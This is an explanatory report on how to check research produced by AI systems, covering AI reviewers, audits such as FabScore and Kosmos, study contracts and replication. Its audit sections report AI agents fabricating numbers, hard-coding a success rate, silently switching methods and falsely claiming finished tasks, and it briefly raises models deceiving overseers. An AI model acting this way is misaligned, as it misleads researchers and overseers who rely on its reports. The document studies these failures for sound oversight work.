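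The clinician's 34% is also a reason for caution about experts. Several clinicians had helped establish which medical answers were wrong and why, but one clinician working alone usually failed to identify the same errors. A critic may therefore report a problem to an expert who would not have noticed it and may not be sure it is real. Recchia and colleagues think a panel of clinicians might have done better.

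No human took part in the science and mathematics comparisons, so their results mean something different. Recchia and colleagues showed o3 the correct and flawed solutions and asked it to describe the first error. It did better than any model working without the correct solution, so models evidently miss some errors that they can recognise once they know the answer. For a new claim, nobody can supply the answer. Even with the correct solution, o3 named a different first error from the solution's author in about a fifth of the science cases. Human annotators in the earlier audit of physics solutions also struggled to agree on where an argument first went wrong.

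Both models and experts had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. Recchia and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to find when an argument ends in a wrong answer, presumably because a wrong answer prompts readers to look for the cause. This is worrying for science, where a paper may reach a plausible conclusion from a flawed analysis.

Detecting a flawed solution and identifying its error also turned out to be separate skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but it was worse at naming the error. A laboratory choosing a critic to direct its experts' attention should test how well it names errors. The laboratory should also consider that many of the errors in these tests were artificial. Some came from models that researchers had told to insert a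 flaw, and a model trying to deceive its overseer might make errors that are harder to find.

Experts can also label the steps of solutions for developers to use in training. Recchia and colleagues describe a dataset, released by Lightman and colleagues in 2023, of 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematics solutions. A system trained on feedback about each step solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than one trained only on whether the final answers were right. Labelling steps takes a lot of work, but a critic trained on the labels can check any number of new solutions. It is unclear whether a critic trained this way on mathematics would also find errors in medicine or law, where arguments rarely divide into such clear steps.

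### Letting an AI reviewer read first

A rubric lists what the grader should look for, and the solutions that models check in FindTheFlaws are fairly short. But an AI reviewer that screens whole papers has to find the important errors among thousands of statements, most of them true. SPOT, a test from 2025, had models look for errors in 83 papers containing 91 known ones. The best recall was 21.1%, or about a fifth of the known errors, and the best precision was 6.1%, which means that about one in 16 of the errors the model reported was one of the known errors.

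At those rates, a reviewer would report over 300 problems to find 19 of the 91 known errors. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded, but an expert would still have had to check each one. The expert might have saved time by reading the papers directly.

These results are old, and current models are much stronger. The AI judge in Lee's experiment also raised 78% of the major weaknesses that the scientists raised. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the judge worked from a rubric that the same scientists had edited. There is also no figure for the judge's false alarms, so it may have the same problem that made SPOT's reviewers impractical.

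A reviewer can also avoid errors by answering "uncertain", as models did in the Propose-Critique-Falsify benchmark (2026). This is useful when it sends a difficult claim to someone who can judge it, but a reviewer that answered "uncertain" to every claim would make no errors and save no work. If a reviewer marks 800 of 1,000 claims as uncertain and is right about 190 of the other 200, its error rate on those 200 is only 5%, but experts still have to read the 800. To compare reviewers fairly, a journal would need to know how many claims each one decides as well as how often it is right.

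FactReview (2026) runs the code behind a claim as well as reading the paper, so it can catch a number that the code does not produce, however convincing the paper is. It can help only where there is code to run, which rules out most claims about wet-lab experiments. Like any reproduction, it would also miss a flaw in the experiment itself, such as the small token budget in GPT-6 Astra's pilot.

### When AI reviewers agree

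A journal might ask several AI reviewers to read each paper and send experts only the papers on which the reviewers disagree. Three reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss fewer than 1% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they all missed the same errors. Leading models are somewhere in between. Hossain and colleagues' average correlation of 0.56 comes from a task in which models chose the better of two answers, and the figure for reviewing papers could be higher or lower.

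Models from different companies are likely to make the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same text, so if a field's papers and textbooks repeat a wrong assumption, every model is likely to have learned it. The models may then all reject a new result that contradicts the assumption, or accept a false one that fits it. If developers also train their models on the opinions of similar human raters, the models may all favour the same confident style. They will also all miss problems that take unpublished laboratory experience to recognise.

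Repeated verdicts from one model are even weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues had two AI judges grade the same 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Claude was more consistent on individual rubric items, but a paper had to pass every relevant item, so one changed rating could change the overall grade.

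Consistency is also weak evidence of a judge's accuracy. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict every time on whether a paper met all the conditions, but this is easy when hardly any paper comes close. In the main experiment, it also graded papers written by its own model, and those ranked first among the nine agents on both honesty and scientific requirements. They may have been the best papers, but the scientists' check can't confirm this because it covered only papers from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

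A journal could give its reviewers papers with known errors, much as FindTheFlaws does with shorter solutions, and count the errors that all of them miss. Known errors may not resemble the ones in new work, so experts should also read a random sample of the papers that every reviewer approved. If experts read only the disputed papers, they will never see an error that all the reviewers missed.

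## Audits of research produced by AI systems

Most of the experiments described so far tested judges on claims whose truth the experimenters knew. An audit instead checks work that an AI system has already produced, by rerunning code, looking up sources or working through proofs. It can show how often the claims are wrong and which errors the original reviewers missed.

### From idea to manuscript

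The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, is one of the best-known automated scientists. It does machine-learning research, so all its experiments run on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it produces a paper in four phases.

In the first phase, a language model proposes research ideas, each with a plan for testing it. The system searches an academic database and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

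In the second phase, the system runs experiments. In its more independent mode, it writes its own code and tries many versions of an experiment, branching out from the ones that work. If the code crashes or another model flags the plots as misleading, the system marks that version as faulty and may try to repair it. The work has four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and testing how much each component contributes. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next, and the system drops the others.

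The system then fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and runs up to 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI-written paper can cost as little as $15, and that a newer system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours (nine and a half days) of continuous running. A reviewer who spent one working day on each paper would need nearly five months to read them all.

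### One acceptance out of three

With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as it had planned to do with all three.

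The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical submissions would get in, and the chance of at least one getting in would be 97%. The result therefore shows that the system can write a paper that reviewers rate as highly as ordinary workshop papers, but three papers are too few to show how often.

The team also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and checked that the code ran and matched the idea, so an unattended run would probably do worse. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met that of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. Lu and colleagues list common faults in the system's papers, including undeveloped ideas, code that implements the main idea incorrectly, and inaccurate citations.

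They also report that newer models write better papers, but this finding relies on the automated reviewer's scores. On papers from 2025, the reviewer matched the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 66% in both cases. However, the automated reviewer erred towards accepting papers, while human reviewers erred towards rejecting them. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and the comparable figure for people was 17%. If only 10% of submissions deserved acceptance, about 15% of the papers accepted by the automated reviewer would deserve it, compared with 24% for human reviewers.

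### What developers release

Outsiders can audit a system's work only if its developers release enough material. Ding and colleagues read the papers, appendices and available code for 24 runnable research systems and recorded what the developers had disclosed.

| Disclosed | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
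| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and an execution trace is a log of what the system did. Someone who reruns the code without them may get a different result and be unable to tell whether the paper was wrong or the difference was due to chance. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so fewer than 20 systems may have usable code.

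Nine of the systems use the results of one experiment to choose the next step. Ding and colleagues count this feedback loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines whether the hypothesis needs revising. Seven of the nine use an internal score or benchmark result instead. Another system's developers describe a loop but have released nothing that shows how it works.

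The only system in the sample with an externally validated loop is CAMEO, a 2020 materials project that predates research agents based on language models. In CAMEO, a measurement of the material determines which experiment comes next. ChatBattery, which uses a language model, also involves laboratory work, but only to confirm its final candidate. In the sampled systems based on language models, an early mistake could therefore steer many later steps before any outside evidence corrected it.

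One person classified all the systems, and a second person reclassified ten of them. They agreed on 90% of the judgements about released material, but only 60% of those about novelty checks, 60% of those about selection, and 50% of those about how autonomous a system was. The first person read the full papers, but the second read only abstracts, which rarely mention such details. The comparison therefore leaves the first reading largely unconfirmed, though it doesn't show that reading was wrong. Ding and colleagues regard the more interpretive figures as indications of direction. The figures for code and seeds are firmer than those for novelty checks, and the finding about loops depends on one person's reading of a small sample.

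### Reported numbers and the code behind them

Where developers release code, an auditor can test whether it produces the numbers in the paper. Chen, Zhao and colleagues automated this test in *FABSCORE*. Their tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent to list every numerical result and figure in a paper. The agent looks for the origin of each in the code and runs the code if reading it is not enough. FabScore records a "fabrication" when the paper's data or procedure differs from the code's, or when the reported result differs from the actual one. The term does not imply an intention to deceive.

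The team applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. It verified half of them, could not check 28.8%, and classified 21.2% as fabricated. The papers came from three automated scientists and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims it could not check | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
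|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers appear to contain much less fabrication than the rejected ones, partly because FabScore could not check most of the accepted papers' claims. Of the claims it could check, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, so acceptance was a weak sign of better work.

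FARS, the newest system, did far better than the rest, perhaps because it used stronger models and divided the work among several agents. Developers can evidently prevent most errors of this kind. But one FARS paper reported an effect of about 10 percentage points, although the effect in its results file was 2.2.

Most fabrications were in the experimental procedure. In 45% of those, the AI system had replaced part of the experiment with simulated or fixed values. One conference paper reported that the system under test reached its goal in 85.5% of trials. The code set this success rate to 85% and added random noise, but a reader of the paper would have had no reason to doubt the number.

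The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore found in the conference papers, and about only 10.2% of the fabricated procedures. Reviews that caught a fabrication usually did so because the paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% of them pointed to a mismatch with the code.

Six researchers checked the fabrications that FabScore reported in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of the 144, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications it had missed, because that would have taken too long. Chen and colleagues also ran FabScore on the same papers with a different coding agent. This version raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 fabrications. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the version used for the main results missed at least 128. The true rate of fabrication is therefore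 probably higher than 21.2%.

### Claims of success during the work

An agent can also falsely report, while it is working, that it has finished a task. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small computing tasks, such as training an image model, and instructed it to reflect on and criticise its work. The agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but none passed verification.

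A task passed only if MLflow, a program that records experiments, contained a finished run and the required files. But this version of the agent did not have to record its runs, so the result shows that it gave no evidence for its claims, not that it did none of the work.

EviBound adds two checks. Before a task starts, the agent must specify what evidence will show that it succeeded, and afterwards a program looks for that evidence in the records. With both checks, seven of eight tasks passed, and the eighth never ran because its plan contained placeholder values. Total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes. Eight tasks with one old model are weak evidence. Because the program mostly confirms that records and files exist, the script that set its own success rate to 85% could have passed.

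Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe in more detail how such failures develop. They built a system of six AI agents, used Claude Code to run the experiments and write the papers, and attempted four research ideas. Three failed during the experiments or the evaluation of the results.

One failed attempt was meant to combine two published methods for planning inside a simulated world. Training ran into time limits with only 1% of the steps complete. The coding agent then rewrote the program to use a simpler, more familiar method, abandoning the idea the experiment was meant to test. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift", and it affected several of the attempts.

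They describe five other recurring failures. The agents used outdated software despite instructions to the contrary, lost track of earlier decisions in long sessions, declared success when an experiment had plainly failed, lacked specialist knowledge, and designed weak experiments.

The fourth attempt produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The paper also passed the organisers' audit of its code. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer thought the paper was sound but objected that it compared the method mostly with simple alternatives. Before submission, people had used Claude Code to tone down overoptimistic claims in the draft, so the reviewers saw a more cautious paper than the system would have written alone.

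### Grading Kosmos by type of claim

A number can match the code and still support the wrong conclusion. An audit of Kosmos, an automated scientist from Edison Scientific, gives separate results for numbers and conclusions. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either an analysis or a publication.

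In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports by the Kosmos AI system. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves before marking each statement as supported or refuted.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
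| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

A synthesis statement interprets the results, often by combining an analysis with published findings. The percentages imply a sample of only 19 such statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be between about a third and four-fifths.

There are good reasons to expect synthesis to be the weakest part. An expert can rerun an analysis or look up what a paper found, but no single calculation or source settles what the findings mean together, so the expert has to consider other explanations and decide whether the evidence rules them out. Mitchener and colleagues attribute many of the errors to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important, and the experts noted that it often overstated its claims.

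In one of the reports, a correct analysis led to an unsupported conclusion. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled, and its figures matched the original team's almost exactly. Like the original team, it inferred that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but it also ruled out that the brain was making new ones. The data recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and ruling out new production would require measuring how fast the chemicals form. An expert therefore could not have settled the claim from this dataset, however carefully they checked the code.

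Collaborating scientists estimated that one full run did as much work as they would do in about six months. That estimate excludes the time needed to check the results. An average report contains three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims, so at an hour per claim, an expert would need at least two working weeks to check it. At the overall accuracy rate, about five of the 25 claims behind each discovery would be wrong, and the expert would not know in advance which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can yet reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

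### Two hundred answers to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia's AI verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, judged 212 of the answers potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these answers, and *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve were too ambiguous to mark as right or wrong.

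| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI verifier passed about two wrong proofs for every valid one. Nobody graded the 488 answers it rejected, so there is no estimate of how many were correct.

Most of the 50 answers in the middle row came from ambiguous terms or notation. The website explains its conventions, but the team had not given Aletheia that explanation, so some of these misreadings were avoidable. Others came from errors in the problem statements. In one case, Erdős had misstated the problem in a paper, and Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version.

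#### What the grading took

Most of the mathematicians on the team were not specialists in the relevant areas. They made a quick first pass to remove wrong answers, accepting some mistakes, and cut the list to 27. Specialists then read those closely and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new.

Even experts did not always agree whether a proof was correct. The original answer to problem 1051 appealed at one point to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. Of the five mathematicians who read it, four thought this was acceptable and one thought it was too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it, so in the paper the team used an answer from another run.

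However, Feng and colleagues spent the most effort on finding out whether each solution already existed and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, rather than on checking correctness. For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia had itself found a published solution. For four others, it had produced a proof, and people later found an earlier one. Four results still appeared to be new, down from nine at an earlier stage. The count fell as the team searched further and outside experts responded, and some corrections came only after the paper was public.

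The earlier solutions were easy to miss. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answered one problem, apparently without the paper's authors noticing. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia might also have learned such solutions during training and reproduced them without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

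The team judged that none of the four new results would merit a research paper on its own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly says the AI solutions to Erdős problems from early 2026 were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. AI systems have since proved far harder theorems, so the 68.5% error rate is weak evidence of how often current models err. Lean can now check many proofs, but it would not have helped with the questions of novelty and intended meaning, which took the most work here.

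Feng and colleagues criticise much of the evidence that AI speeds up science because it includes only the successes. In their own project, mathematicians graded 50 answers for each new result. A fair estimate of the time saved would subtract the time spent grading the other 49.

### What the finished paper leaves out

Each of these audits needed something beyond the paper, such as the code, a fresh analysis or a search of the literature. Even the paper and its code together may not reveal what the researchers originally planned. If the agent that switched to a simpler method had finished its experiments and described that method accurately, FabScore would have found no mismatch, even though the study was no longer the one its designers had approved. The versions that The AI Scientist discards during its search can be just as hard to see, and selecting from many attempts can make a false claim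 look convincing.

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose writing a *study contract* before the work begins. The contract states the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures of success, the planned runs and the evidence each claim will need. A person approves it, and the AI system cannot change it afterwards without new approval.

Suppose a contract specifies 24 runs and the paper reports 20. The 20 results may be consistent, so a reviewer who sees only the paper has no reason to ask about the other four. If they crashed because the method is unstable, leaving them out makes the method look more reliable than it is. A reviewer who has the contract can require an explanation for all 24. Repeating a failed run does not add to the total, so a system can't hide a failure by trying again until it succeeds.

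Even a more skilled reviewer would need to know which tests a study's contract required. Suppose two studies have identical files, and neither set includes a certain test. The first study's contract required the test, but the second's made it optional. Only the first study broke its contract, but a reviewer who sees only the files must treat them alike.

Waks and Glocker illustrated the point with eight pairs of study files they had written. One version in each pair was sound and the other had a fault. Eighteen AI judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic assessed each version separately, without the contract. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as a claim about the outside world that rested only on internal data, and 16 to 18 judges flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions that few judges noticed. Two judges noticed that one study lacked a description of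 how its data were divided, and one judge noticed that another lacked a required results file.

No judge declared a faulty study sound. When they didn't flag a fault, they mostly declined to decide, which they had been instructed to do if the files contained too little information. They also declined to decide in 63 of the 144 assessments of sound studies, so a journal that relied on them would still need experts to check many papers.

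A simple program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. The comparison with the judges was unfair because the program also had a rule written for each fault. Waks and Glocker say a proper test would give the judges and the program the same information, but they have not yet run one.

A rigid contract could prevent an AI system from responding to what it finds, which is much of the reason to use such a system. Waks and Glocker would therefore let the contract specify in advance which changes the system may make, such as when it may stop early or add runs. Any other change would need new approval, or the paper would have to label the result as exploratory. They have built only part of this so far.

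Someone would also need to approve each contract, and judging whether a planned study could answer its question takes expertise. AI systems rewarded for fulfilling contracts might learn to propose easy, trivial studies. Software that the AI system cannot alter must record what happened, since otherwise the system could invent runs it never did. Even a study that follows its contract exactly can reach a false conclusion if its data were misleading.

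## Claims that only a replication can settle

Even when a study's code, logs and plan show that an AI system did the work it describes and reported it accurately, the result may still be wrong. For many claims, someone has to repeat the work with new data or in another laboratory to find out whether the result is true.

### Rerunning a computation

Machine-learning research is relatively easy to repeat, because it needs computers but no laboratory. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate papers in the field. Each agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and has to write all the code itself, without looking at the original code. It submits the code with a script that runs every experiment, and the graders run that script on a clean machine.

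For each of the 20 papers, the team and at least one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric structured as a tree. The trees end in a total of 8,316 small yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the code implements a particular step, whether an experiment ran, or whether the output matches a published result. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores beneath it, so a branch with two requirements scores 75% if the agent meets the one with a weight of 3 and fails the one with a weight of 1. Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so an AI judge does it, which cost about $66 per paper at launch.

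The best agent at launch, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. The agents were much better at writing plausible code than at getting it to run and match the published results. These scores are from April 2025. Models now write research code far more reliably, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

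PaperBench also treats the published result as the right answer. If the original result was a fluke, an agent that repeated the experiment correctly would get a different result and lose marks. A high score shows that an agent can carry out this kind of research, but when an agent's result differs from the paper's, someone still has to work out which is wrong.

Computational work is also hard to repeat, particularly studies of language models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) started with 86 papers from two software-engineering conferences and attempted to reproduce the 18 that used OpenAI's models and had released their materials. Only five had materials that were fit to run. Of those five, none reproduced fully, two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not reproduce.

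These failures don't show that the original claims were false. A company can change or withdraw the model a study used, and after that nobody can run the same experiment, though the claim may have been true of the original model.

A successful rerun can also confirm a wrong claim, because it repeats any mistake in the original. One such mistake is leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look more accurate than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. For example, several studies reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and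 Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models' advantage disappeared.

A careful reader of the original code might spot the leak, but that takes skill. Testing the model on wars that began after the researchers finished it would reveal the problem even to someone who had never heard of leakage, though they might have to wait years for enough wars.

### Drugs that work in a dish

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The work reports three tests in biology, each with a different kind of evidence.

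In the first, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked a few candidates from its ranked list, and a laboratory tested them on leukaemia cells. Several slowed the cells' growth at concentrations that patients could plausibly tolerate. This is real evidence, but many compounds that harm cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, and nobody had tested these candidates against the disease in animals or people. It is also hard to tell how good the system's list was, because nobody tested the drugs the specialists passed over.

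*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) compares drug targets suggested by Co-Scientist with targets the researchers chose themselves. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of protein, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in liver tissue grown in the laboratory. The researchers chose two targets, and drugs against those did not work. With so few targets, the difference could easily be luck, but more tests of this kind would show whether the system chooses better than experts do.

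The third test needed no new experiment, because a team at Imperial College London had already found how a type of mobile DNA spreads between species of bacteria. The DNA borrows tails from different viruses, which lets it enter different hosts. The team had not published this finding, so Co-Scientist could not have read it, but the system ranked the same explanation first after two days of work. However, *New Scientist* reported that the system had been given an earlier paper by the same team that already contained a key part of the answer. The test is therefore good evidence that the system can combine published clues, but weaker evidence that it can predict what nobody has yet seen.

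Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, went further by using one experiment's results to plan the next. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the retina's support cells clear away debris. It then suggested drugs, an AI judge ranked them by comparing pairs, and people tested ten of them on cultured cells.

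One of the ten, a compound called Y-27632, made the cells take up more debris. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound affected, and its analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells pump out fats. In a second round of drug tests, ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, worked better than Y-27632. People did all the laboratory work, while Robin chose the approach and analysed the data.

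The experiments support the claim that ripasudil increases debris uptake in these cells. They do not show whether it does the same in a human eye, whether that would slow sight loss, or whether the fat-pumping gene is involved. Ding and colleagues rate systems with a laboratory check above those that check themselves only with software, and Robin deserves the higher rating for the claim it tested. The claim that matters to patients, that the drug would slow their sight loss, is much larger. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, and ripasudil had not entered one for this disease.

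Zitnik and colleagues write that the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal in AI-driven biomedicine. Robin's two rounds fit that description. They show that the process can work, but they covered only one disease and one leading candidate, so they can't show how often it works.

### New materials or known ones

In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). Its 58 targets were compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. For each one, software proposed a recipe, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument measured the product with X-rays. If too little of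 the target had formed, the software tried another recipe.

Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. A-Lab's software looked for the mixture of crystal structures that best fit each pattern. An attempt counted as a success if the target structure made up at least half of the sample.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's fits were so poor that a trained crystallographer would have rejected them. Their other main objection was that many of the products were probably known disordered compounds that the software had mistaken for new ordered ones. A calculation may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, fixed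 positions, but in a real sample the same metals may share those positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered version for decades. The two versions can have almost the same X-ray pattern, differing only in a few faint peaks.

The calculations used to choose the targets assumed ordered crystals, and the software compared the measurements with patterns derived from those calculations. Because the check relied on the same assumption as the claim, it could miss an error in that assumption, much as two AI models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

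Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The dispute left little doubt that the robots could follow recipes and make inorganic powders without help. The critics' analysis undermined the claim that those powders were new materials, which was the claim that had made the news. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude that success depended on trustworthy identification of the products.

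A judge who knew no chemistry would have had good reason to accept the original claim, because A-Lab had made physical samples, measured them and published the results in *Nature*. Making more samples would not have exposed the mistake, because the software would have misinterpreted them in the same way, so a crystallographer had to check the claim.

### A pattern with no known function

Anthropic's enzyme system was at an earlier stage when the company announced it in September 2026. The company calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a family of these enzymes in large viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about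 200 letters long.

Constantin reports that about 950 agents searched for 21.5 hours without human input, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it. People then had only about 20 reports to read. This was an impressive way to ration expert attention, but nobody has estimated how many interesting systems the agents passed over.

#### What the data settle

Any biologist can look up the sequences and confirm that the repeats exist, with between 3 and 21 copies in each array. The arrays lack the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR, so they resemble CRISPR only in layout. Anthropic's laboratory found that cells copy the array into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That is a lot of RNA for DNA with no function, so the array probably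 does something.

#### What experiments still have to answer

Constantin adds that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. A laboratory could purify the enzyme, supply it with the RNAs and see whether it makes DNA. It could also disable each part of the system in turn and see how this affects the virus. Until someone does this, the suggestion that ART might lead to a gene-editing tool rests on ART's similarity to systems that biologists already understand.

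Biologists who commented on the work mostly agreed about this gap, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes several of them. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that it demonstrates neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents' use of judgement was a real advance, but said that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

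#### Who found it, and how independently

The sharper dispute is about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". He says he described the system in 2022 (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus*). He had used Claude heavily in his research and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account.

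Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove that it did. According to Recul, he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The company told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

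Outsiders have not yet been able to compare the records that could settle this dispute, so they have to weigh one side's account against the other's. Dated drafts of Mestre's dissertation would show what he knew and when, Anthropic's training records would show whether his material could have reached the model, and the full instructions would show how much guidance the agents had.

Yoon and colleagues' session transcripts show that the agent that spotted the repeats compared them with known systems only afterwards. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it credible that Claude could have spotted the pattern unaided, but it doesn't rule out that something the model had learned earlier made this enzyme seem worth a closer look.

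The outcome affects how much evidence the agreement between the two groups provides, but not whether the array exists. If the groups found the same system independently, each finding supports the other much as a replication would, but if one depended on the other, they amount to a single finding. Novelty is even harder to check here than it was for the Erdős problems, because a literature search can't find an unpublished dissertation.

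### What it costs to repeat an experiment

Large projects that repeat human-led experiments give some idea of how much money and time it would take to replicate AI-generated claims. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. According to *Science*, each experiment cost about $53,000 on average and took nearly four years. Much of that time went to planning and paperwork, which are part of a careful replication.

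*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) used five yes-or-no criteria to judge whether numerical results replicated. Where the original experiment had found an effect, 40% of the replications succeeded on at least three of the five. Across all the original effects, the median effect size in the replications was 85% smaller than the original median.

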